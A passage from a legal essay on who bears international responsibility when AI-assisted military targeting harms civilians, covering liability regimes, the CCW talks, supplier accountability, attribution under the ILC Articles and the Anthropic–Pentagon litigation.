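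Nuclear law takes the opposite approach. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable and largely shields its suppliers, so a victim need not find out whose part failed. Under an equivalent rule for military AI, A alone would pay the victim and could then recover what its contracts with suppliers allowed. A would also have a reason to insist on notice of every update. This rule seems a better fit for a system whose model can change from week to week, although it gives supplier states little direct reason to be careful.

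A more basic problem with the comparison to space is that weapons are meant to cause damage. A satellite hits a house only when something has gone wrong, but a bomb may hit one because the attacker missed, misidentified the house, or accepted its loss as proportionate to the value of a target next door. A rule that covered only malfunctions would have to separate these cases, so the parties would again argue about what the officers intended and what the software showed them. Crootof's 2022 proposal avoids that argument by covering all civilian harm, but it would cost states much more.

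Causation is also harder to prove than it was for Canada, which could collect pieces of the satellite. A crater in E does not show whether software nominated the target, and A could argue that its officer's approval caused the strike, not the model. If only AI errors led to automatic payment, A would have a reason to deny using AI.

### Objections to paying for lawful harm

A duty to pay for harm does not always imply wrongdoing. National governments compensate people whose land they lawfully take for a road. Article 27 of the Articles also leaves open whether a state must compensate for material loss when a recognised excuse, such as *force majeure*, makes its conduct lawful. Because the rule of proportionality permits some civilian deaths, critics may fear that compulsory payment would make lawful attacks look wrongful, but these examples make that objection only partly convincing. However,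 the Articles do not create a general duty to pay for lawful harm.

States also pay voluntarily. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and described the payment as voluntary. But China was a powerful state with which the United States wanted good relations, and a family in E may have no such backing. A binding rule would help most where a government has no diplomatic reason to pay.

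Deterrence could suffer if payment replaced blame. In the example above, five wrong strikes would cost A $2.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of an air campaign. A rich state might treat compensation as a fee and pay promptly to avoid an inquiry. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, as civil and criminal law do within a state. A treaty could also provide that accepting payment does not end a claim for breach. It is hard to know how much either measure would help, because no comparable scheme has operated during a war.

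The objection that states would never agree is much stronger. States accepted absolute liability for space objects when the likely accidents were few. An air campaign like the one against Iran can hit thousands of targets in a few weeks, and under Crootof's broader rule every strike that harmed a civilian could lead to a claim. Governments have also excluded war from other liability treaties. The Vienna Convention, for example, exempts a nuclear operator from liability when an act of armed conflict directly causes the accident. The talks in Geneva give little reason to expect a change.

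### Responsibility in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the most recent protocol dates from 2003.

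From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement. Box V of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, deals with responsibility. Under this draft, States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons throughout the weapons' life cycle, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, and should give personnel understandable interfaces, guidance and training. They must also take appropriate steps against violations by people under their jurisdiction or on their territory, and have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law.

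Box V would not require a state to pay for harm when it had broken no rule. The duty to investigate also covers only possible violations, so A might avoid an inquiry by treating the strike as an accident from the start.

A further rolling text followed on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report in July, according to the document list of the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The group weakened parts of the draft at its last session, from 31 August to 4 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate, Russia asked to delete the paragraph on investigations as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan answered that the paragraph left each state to choose its own mechanism. Later that week, In den Bosch cut the paragraph to what he called "the essence".

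Pakistan also defended a requirement that the weapons be traceable and explainable, arguing that otherwise nobody could establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after an attack. The final report omits both terms. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text.

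The group adopted the report by consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said that international humanitarian law already applied fully to weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, and favours voluntary norms. This position does not address Crootof's complaint that an attacker can comply with existing law and still leave victims without a remedy.

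Supporters of a treaty are not asking for her solution either. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither addition concerns compensation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed Box V's provisions on human responsibility and training in its statement to the experts but did not propose a liability rule.

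New prohibitions could still reduce the gap by turning some accidents into breaches. If a treaty limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a state that used one against a civilian bus would break the rule even if it had reason to think the bus was carrying soldiers. The victims could then claim reparation under the ordinary law of state responsibility, without a separate liability scheme.

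### The November 2026 Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold reports. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had already proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). They could not overcome opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, so the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. According to Jurist, the parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes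 a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Even a binding protocol would need a liability provision, which the December 2025 text did not contain.

### Suppliers and decision-support systems in the Geneva texts

The rolling text of December 2025 sets out no duties for suppliers. The closest it came to a rule for supplier states was a paragraph under which states were not to manufacture or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch removed that paragraph in September 2026, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers. The adopted report also leaves out references to design and development, when suppliers do much of their work.

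The December text would also have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This is directly relevant to the secret update, but A cannot review a change it does not know about, and the text does not require the company to report one. Before the final report was adopted, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should require the sharing of source code or training data.

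The talks mostly do not cover decision-support systems. The December text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description does not fit A's software, or Maven as publicly demonstrated, because a person decides on each strike.

The boundary may be less firm than it looks. Shortly before the group adopted the final report, In den Bosch said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. If A connected its software to armed drones so that the combination could complete an attack on its own, the whole system might count as an autonomous weapon even if A kept an officer to approve each target. Türkiye stressed that the definition was only descriptive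 and left room for a different understanding later.

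## The view that suppliers and their home states escape

The company that secretly updated State A's system owes the families nothing under the law of state responsibility, and its home state, B, can say it knew nothing about the change. Some lawyers and many campaign groups see this as a serious gap, because the law puts no pressure on the people best placed to prevent the error.

### How design choices affect an attack

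Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) name several choices by companies that can affect compliance with IHL. Companies select the training data, decide how much the system does by itself, and test it in conditions that may or may not resemble a war. They also set the thresholds at which the software classifies something as a target.

Suppose A's system gives every building in a city a score between 0 and 1 and nominates those above 0.9. It nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are not lawful targets. The company then lowers the threshold to 0.8, and the system nominates 1,500 buildings and is wrong about 135 of them, the same 9% error rate that followed the secret update. The change adds 385 lawful targets and 115 mistakes. The company's engineers helped decide how many homes and clinics would appear on the officers' screens, although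 they picked no individual building. IHL requires the attacker to weigh the risk to civilians, and here the company has done some of that weighing in advance.

Marta Bo, also of SIPRI, argues in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that when an autonomous weapon system (AWS) makes an error, it is likely to result from a series of linked errors by people and machines. She therefore wants accountability for the errors of the whole system. The Articles make that difficult when a company caused some of those errors.

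### Companies and supplier states under the Articles

To hold a supplier's home state responsible, a claimant has to show that it directed or controlled the company, knowingly helped the deploying state to break the law, or failed in a duty to supervise its own industry. Each is hard to prove. Meanwhile, the home state may license the export, tax the profits and strengthen its alliance with the deploying state.

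Whether an update counts as B's act can depend on who wrote the code. If a laboratory in B's defence ministry had written it, the update would have been B's own act, because the laboratory is a state organ. If a private company writes the same update, it may not be B's act, even though the effect on the families in State E is the same.

Maven contains vision models from a government agency and language models from private companies. If an ally used Maven and a vision model labelled a clinic as a barracks, the United States would have acted through its agency, but a claimant would still have to show which obligation the United States had breached by doing so. If a language model misread a report about the same clinic, the United States could answer that a company built the model.

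### Evidence that companies set the limits

In June 2026 the campaign groups PAX and Privacy International published *When algorithms go to war*, a survey of how the technology and arms industries are putting data-intensive technologies to military use. It concludes that the two industries are merging into a new military-industrial complex, that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines, and that decision-support systems make meaningful human control impossible.

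Other writers support the finding about red lines. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports that Meta and Google quietly dropped long-standing commitments not to use AI in weapons or surveillance. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI revised its policy to permit some defence work, such as cybersecurity and logistics. After a public backlash, the company added that nobody should use its systems for autonomous weapons or directly for lethal targeting. The article concludes that the limits on AI-enabled force increasingly depend on company policies, which companies can change. OpenAI's models are nevertheless now available in Maven. They may do work other than targeting there, but outsiders cannot easily check.

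The finding about human control is too broad. Even with the same software, an officer who has an hour, fresh images and a lawyer is much better able to reject a nominated target than one who has a few seconds. A court would also need to know whether a supplier's choice led to a particular strike, which an industry-wide survey cannot establish.

### The risk of over-relying on suppliers

Many governments hope to deal with these problems at the design stage. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, the report of an international commission on military AI, says that developers must integrate ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout a system's life. Bruun and Goussac agree that design matters, but warn that states may come to trust their suppliers to deliver lawful systems.

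They doubt that suppliers have the necessary expertise. IHL is largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of the companies they name, which include Anduril, Palantir, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. Some firms that call themselves "responsible" or "ethical" do not list IHL compliance as part of that effort. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a company may employ former military lawyers without advertising for them, or rely on its customer's lawyers, and its website would show neither.

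Their stronger argument is that no company can guarantee in advance that an attack will be lawful, because that depends on the circumstances as well as the software. A model that reliably recognises army lorries in a desert may fail in a city where aid agencies drive the same lorries. Bruun and Goussac want states to remain able to check suppliers' claims independently, for instance through their own tests and contracts that require disclosure.

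Over-reliance on a supplier's assurances could create an accountability gap even if everyone acted in good faith. The company tells A that its system is lawful by design, and A's officers believe this and check it less. If a strike goes wrong, the company says that IHL binds states, and A says that it reasonably trusted the experts. A's defence might fail in court, but it will sound more reasonable the more governments treat lawful design as a supplier's job.

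### Criminal liability of company staff

A prosecutor could instead charge the people who work for a supplier. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers those who help commit a war crime as well as those who carry it out. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), by Rosa Villar Orero, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the statute.

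The International Criminal Court can try only people, not companies. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the court's statute in 1998, but the proposal failed, as *Of Code and Consequence* recounts. The article also cites the Zyklon B case as an example of a court holding industrialists individually responsible. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and he knew what it was for. It also sentenced his deputy to death, but it acquitted a technician after its legal adviser asked whether the man could have influenced or prevented the supply. On that reasoning, an executive who signs a contract with an army is at greater risk of conviction than an engineer who has no say over sales.

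The Rome Statute seems to demand more than knowledge. Article 25(3)(c) requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an executive can reply that the purpose was to make money. Article 25(3)(d) fits suppliers' conduct better because it covers a person who intentionally contributes to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject strict liability and ask judges to adapt accessory liability and command responsibility instead. Their case study is Lavender and Gospel, Israel's decision-support systems in Gaza. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* explains that command responsibility holds superiors responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It may help prosecute generals, but software executives do not command the officers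 who approve targets.

Criminal law is of little use in the State A example. In the version with the update, A's officers believed they were attacking a military target. If they committed no war crime, the company's engineers cannot be accomplices to one. Officers who approved a nomination without checking it may have been careless without intending to hit civilians, and the court generally requires intent and knowledge. Accomplice liability is much more promising where an army deliberately attacks civilians and a supplier continues its service after learning of it.

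The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction is also limited. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Rome Statute, so the court could not ordinarily try an American executive over strikes on Iran, though it could try a national of a member state who worked for the same company. Palestine is a party, so the court can examine crimes committed in Gaza whatever the suspect's nationality.

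National courts can also try suppliers. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq a chemical for making mustard gas. But he had shipped an ingredient of a banned weapon to a government known to use that weapon, whereas most military AI has lawful uses. A conviction would not make the supplier's home state responsible either, since the Rome Statute does not change the rules on state responsibility.

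### Human rights duties and voluntary standards

Campaigners also appeal to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, every company should respect human rights, and in wartime international humanitarian law as well, even if its home government does not require it. The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them.

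Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which other organisations and individuals also signed, applies the principles to the whole AI supply chain, from model developers to data storage. A company that causes or contributes to abuses must stop, and one that is merely linked to them should use its influence to end them. In the State A example, the maker of the updated model probably contributed to the harm, while the owner of the data centre in State C may only be linked to it. The principles therefore set expectations for companies that no rule of state responsibility covers.

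The statement concedes that a company may have little control once it has signed a military contract. Its examples are Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with Israel. Suppliers can sometimes still restrict use, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But a customer can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

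The signatories conclude that companies and states should stop providing AI for choosing and attacking targets. They rely on media reports and official statements about the Iran war, and acknowledge that much about AI's precise role there is unclear. In *Time to address the human rights implications of AI*, Privacy International asks states for a moratorium on using AI, including decision-support systems, in the use of force until agreed rules and effective safeguards are in place. Both demands go far beyond what the Guiding Principles require.

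The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research is trying to work with the industry, and in February 2026 it joined the UN human rights office in launching a programme to write guidelines for companies at an intergovernmental summit on military AI. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) argues for a shared framework on the ground that companies make the important design choices long before deployment. The argument is about policy and does not rest on a study of particular attacks.

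UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is to cover design, data, testing and support after delivery. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners are writing it. The publicly named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others chose to stay anonymous. Contributing creates no commitments, but the guidelines could still matter legally if governments copied them into contracts, because a duty to report every update would then bind the company. In most cases only the customer could enforce such a contract, so the families in E would at most gain better evidence.

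Companies that help to write standards may also weaken them. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Blanchard and Bruun warn that technical advice can turn into undue influence over policy. States have insisted that they alone make decisions about governance, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. The risk is timely because states are due to meet in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 to discuss what they want from rules on military AI.

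### The comparison with older arms makers

Defenders of the existing law answer that arms makers have always shaped weapons, and SIPRI agrees that industry involvement in war is "far from new". The maker of a cluster bomb decides how reliable the fuses are, and so how many bomblets are left unexploded after a war. The army that drops the bomb is still responsible for the attack, and it can refuse to buy one with unreliable fuses.

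The comparison works well for a model that the army tests, accepts and then runs unchanged on its own computers. No manufacturer could change the fuses in bombs already on the aircraft, so the comparison works less well for a service that the supplier can alter during the war, although A still chose to depend on that service.

Critics also fear that blaming suppliers would dilute the deploying state's responsibility. Under the Articles, a company's mistake does not reduce what A owes for its own wrongful act. The greater risk is that a government could, in politics and in arguments about breach, present a bad strike as a software fault and its own officers as deceived customers. Bruun and Goussac therefore insist that the obligation to respect IHL ultimately rests with states. This is a good reason to pursue suppliers in addition to A, rather than to leave them alone.

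### Where the three views part

A lawyer could consistently hold that A is responsible for its unlawful strikes, that victims of lawful ones deserve payment, and that supplier states should do more. But the three views locate the gap in different places and differ on four points.

| Point in dispute | The deploying state answers | New liability rules are needed | Suppliers and their home states escape |
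|---|---|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | The strike is A's act, whoever built the software | The same, but it matters less than who caused the harm | The strike is A's act, but the update was the company's and may be no state's act |
| Was there a breach? | Often, though lawyers disagree about honest mistakes | Perhaps not, and payment should not depend on it | A may blame the supplier, whose own choices IHL does not directly govern |
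| Do supplier states share responsibility? | Possibly, but a claim against A does not need them | Only if a new treaty includes them | They should, but existing rules rarely reach them |
| Can anyone prove the claim and get a hearing? | The claimant needs A's records and a court that A has accepted | The claimant has less to prove, but still needs a court or claims body | Companies in several countries hold the evidence, and courts for disputes between states cannot try them |

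## When a supplier's acts count as acts of a state

State A is responsible for what its air force does, whoever built the software, so victims often do not need to show that a supplier's conduct was also a state's conduct. They may need to if no official did anything wrong. In the secret-update version of the State A example, A's officers may have taken every precaution the law required, while the company released a worse model and warned nobody. If the company's conduct counts as A's, State E can argue that A itself changed its targeting software without telling its officers. Otherwise, A can say that the company did not tell it about the change either.

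Whether a supplier's acts count as acts of a state matters when a company's staff carry out part of an attack, because the person who made the fatal error may not be a soldier. It also matters when a foreign government controls the supplier, because E may then have a claim against that government as well as against A.

The Articles list the rules for when a state is responsible for the conduct of people outside its formal structure. The International Law Commission calls the list "limitative", meaning that a state is not responsible for conduct outside the list unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. Five of the rules could apply to a military AI system's suppliers.

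| Article | Whose conduct it covers | Test | If they disobey the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A body that is an organ in fact, whatever national law calls it | Complete dependence on the state | Still the state's act |
| 5 | A body outside the state that performs public functions | National law gives it governmental authority, and it is using that authority | Still the state's act |
| 6 | An organ on loan from another state | It acts under the borrowing state's exclusive direction and control | Still the borrowing state's act |
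| 8 | Any private person or group | The state's instructions, direction or control | Usually not the state's act, unless the state kept effective control |
| 11 | Anyone | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | Irrelevant, because adoption comes later |

### Complete dependence on the state

Article 4 also covers some bodies that national law does not describe as organs, because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility for its secret police by registering them as a company.

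The International Court of Justice developed the test of complete dependence in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government and had killed and kidnapped civilians. The Court considered whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily that they amounted to an organ of the American state. It found too little evidence for this, and noted that the contras had kept fighting after American military aid ended in 1984.

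In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court likewise did not count the acts of the Bosnian Serb army as Serbia's. The army had murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. It could not have carried out its most important operations without Serbian support, and Serbia paid some of its officers. But the army's leaders had disagreed with Serbia's over strategy, and the Court thought they had kept some real independence.

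Few AI companies will depend on a government more than the Bosnian Serb army did. A start-up whose only customer is A's defence ministry may go bankrupt if it loses the contract, but it can still refuse the ministry's terms, choose its own engineers and look for other customers. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example that comes closer, in which a government forms a team from its own institutions and a private cybersecurity company to handle an emergency, and keeps full authority over what the team does. They think such a team could count as a state organ even without formal status in national law.

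A state can also recruit a supplier's staff. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. Sankar's acts as an Army officer are acts of the United States, but his decisions at Palantir are not, unless another rule applies.

### Governmental authority and organs on loan

Article 5 applies when national law empowers a body outside the state to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission's examples include private prison guards with powers of detention and a railway company with its own police. An arrest by the railway's police counts as an act of the state, but a ticket sale or a purchase of rolling stock does not. Whether the state owns the company does not matter. A claimant also need not show that the state controlled the particular act, so Article 5, where it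 applies, is much more useful to claimants than Article 8.

Choosing whom to attack in a war is a governmental function. If state A's law authorised a company to approve targets, the company's approvals would be A's acts, including any that broke A's rules. Training a model or repairing a server is more like a railway company buying rolling stock, which is not a governmental function. Most suppliers therefore fall outside Article 5, even though their customer is an army.

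The kind of legal authority a company needs is less clear. Chen and colleagues list contracts among the instruments that can confer it. The Commission requires national law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, and calls the category narrow. A procurement contract that only mentions "targeting support" would probably not be enough, but a contract might be if a statute allows the ministry to use it to delegate military decisions.

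Article 6 deals with organs that one state lends to another. In the *Chevreau* case of 1931, a British consul in Persia lost some papers while temporarily running the French consulate. The arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence in that role. The article applies only when the organ works under the borrowing state's exclusive direction and control, so ordinary cooperation between allies does not qualify.

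In the version of the example with the old data, Article 6 would matter if State D had lent A an intelligence team that took orders only from A. The team's use of an outdated location would then be A's act alone. If both states had given the team joint orders, its conduct could be attributable to both. In the example itself, D's intelligence service stayed under D's command, so passing on the data was D's act. Article 6 never applies to a foreign company's engineers, because they are not a state organ.

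### Effective control and overall control

Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An instruction is an order or request to do something. Chen and colleagues describe direction as continuing guidance that falls short of express instructions. Most of the case law is about control.

*Nicaragua* shows the legal difference between instructing people and supporting them. The Court held the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan harbours because the people who laid the mines were in the pay of American agencies and acting on their instructions. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians, although American agencies had helped to plan contra operations and choose targets. That would have required proof that the United States had effective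 control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States still lost much of the case, because arming and training the contras was its own conduct and broke its obligations.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed an easier test in its *Tadić* appeal judgment of 1999. Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes against Bosnian Muslims, and the judges had to decide whether the war was international. They held that an organised armed group's acts count as a state's if the state has overall control of the group, even if it did not order the particular crime. A state has overall control if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to coordinate or plan its military activity.

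The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. It accepted that the test might be suitable for classifying a war as international, but thought that using it for attribution would make states responsible for wrongful conduct too weakly connected to them. It instead required the state to have had effective control of each operation in which violations occurred, or to have given instructions for it. Chen and colleagues report that most courts and writers prefer effective control, while a minority favour overall control for organised groups.

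Critics of effective control argue, with good reason, that a government that knows the test can avoid responsibility for covert operations by funding a group and helping with its plans but never supervising a particular attack. Adopting overall control would help victims of AI errors less than it seems, though, because the *Tadić* test was for organised armed groups, and a software company is not armed. For individuals and less organised groups, the tribunal required specific instructions or later public approval. The choice of test could therefore matter a great deal if A gave its targeting system to a private militia, but much less if A bought the system from an ordinary company.

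Software also makes it harder to identify which operation the state must control. If officials in State B supervise a company's release of a model in March, and A uses the model in a strike in June, B has controlled the release but not the strike. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, the instructions, direction or control must relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct. E could therefore attribute the release to B, but would have to show that releasing the model was itself a breach. To attribute the strike to B, E would need evidence that B controlled the strike.

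### Adoption after the event

A state can also become responsible for someone else's conduct by adopting it afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But it held that the continuing occupation and the detention of the hostages became acts of the Iranian state when Ayatollah Khomeini publicly endorsed the occupation and decided that it should continue.

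Article 11 requires a state to both acknowledge and adopt the conduct. According to Chen and colleagues, the government must do this clearly and at the highest level, and neither approving of the conduct nor benefiting from it is enough. A minister in B might adopt a national company's update by announcing that it was B's own contribution to A's war and that B takes responsibility for it. Boasting that the company's software is winning the war would not adopt the update.

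Victims will rarely need to rely on Article 11 in a claim against A. If A's commanders keep using the model after learning that it has a defect, their decision to do so is already attributable to A.

### Purchase contracts and instructions to act

When a state buys a model, the purchase is an act of that state, but this does not make everything the seller does under the contract an act of the state. Governments confirmed this for military contractors in the Montreux Document, which came from an initiative by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Seventeen states, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, supported it when it was completed in 2008. It is not binding, but it sets out what those states accepted as existing law.

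The document says that hiring a contractor does not by itself make a state responsible for the contractor's acts. The state is responsible for the acts of contractors who join its armed forces, belong to units under a command responsible to it, exercise governmental authority, or act on its instructions or under its effective control. It also keeps its own obligations under international humanitarian law when it hires a company.

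These points are settled among the supporting states. It is less certain which AI suppliers count as private military and security companies. The document defines such companies by what they do, whatever they call themselves, and its definition includes maintaining and operating weapons systems. A company that runs A's targeting platform during a war has a good chance of meeting the definition, but one that sells A the same chatbot it sells to banks probably does not. The document was written with guards, trainers and technicians in mind and does not deal with software updates.

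A contract usually specifies a result, such as a model that is wrong about no more than 2% of its nominations, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. If the company itself chose to lower the system's nomination threshold, the contract does not make that choice A's conduct. An instruction is more specific. An engineer who lowered the threshold because A's colonel told them to do so before the next morning's strikes acted on A's instructions.

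In practice, an officer may ask only for 1,500 nominations a day instead of 1,000 and not care how the company produces them. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that somebody will carry them out unlawfully. In doubtful cases, the test is whether the conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Lowering the threshold is an obvious way to get more nominations, so A would struggle to argue that this went beyond the task. If the company had also switched off the check against A's no-strike list to make the software faster, A could more plausibly argue that doing so went beyond the task.

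### Engineers in a targeting cell

Sitting with the officers who plan attacks does not make a supplier's engineers soldiers. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 treats supply contractors who accompany an army as civilians unless they belong to the armed forces.

The engineer's task and the officers' power over it matter more than where the engineer works. An engineer who restarts a frozen server under a maintenance contract is providing an ordinary commercial service. An engineer who filters the day's target nominations as a colonel directs, and must stop on the colonel's order, is much more likely to be under State A's effective control. If A does have effective control, it remains responsible even if the engineer ignores a particular order.

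Suppose the officers are overwhelmed and let the engineer approve targets alone. Their decision to hand over the approvals is the conduct of a state organ, and so is the attack that follows. It would therefore help A very little to argue that Article 5 does not apply because nobody gave the engineer legal authority to approve targets. E would need to attribute the engineer's conduct to A mainly if A's own personnel had no reasonable way to notice the error, for example because the engineer had altered a map they were entitled to trust.

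Even if the company is from state B and its engineer is a citizen of B, the engineer's work in state A's targeting cell is not B's act unless B's government directs it.

### Remote updates and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Under these tests, the secret update in the State A example was probably not an act of any state. A did not ask for it, and nothing suggests that B's government did. Chen and colleagues note that funding, tools and general support are not enough to attribute a company's acts to a state under Article 8, so B could have given the company research grants without becoming responsible for its releases.

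Whether a supplier's acts count as acts of a state depends heavily on whether the supplier can change a model that is already in use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced unusually detailed evidence on this question. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of the Pentagon's systems.

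The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the technical facts behind the finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access. Anthropic's usage limits were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving it for operations. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests.

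The Pentagon's Emil Michael had written that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

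On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the statute before her, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one.

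According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower statute.

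On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

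The two courts' accounts of control are compatible. Anthropic cannot reach a model already running in the Pentagon's systems, but it largely decides how the next one will behave. Neither fact makes Anthropic's conduct an act of the United States, because Article 8 concerns a state's control over a company, and the courts were examining a company's influence over a product the state used. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology is an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. That may be a good reason to change suppliers, but the test in *Nicaragua* requires control by the state, and an army's dependence on a company does not show it.

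Anthropic's refusal is also strong evidence that it was not completely dependent on the US government. The government had other ways to pressure it. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. If he had used it, Anthropic would have supplied Claude on the government's instructions, but its engineers' choices about how to train the model would have been the government's only if officials had dictated those too.

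The Pentagon's tests are more useful to a victim than any of this. If Anthropic trained a worse model and the Pentagon approved it, the approval would be an act of a US state organ. The victim could then base a claim on careless testing without attributing anything to Anthropic. In the State A example, the company's update went into service without state testing or approval, so E would have to base its claim on A's earlier decision to field the system.

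Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut, and none of it covers models that run on a supplier's own servers. Neither court applied the Articles, and neither had to consider a foreign government's influence over a supplier, because the supplier and the customer were both American.

### Cloud operators

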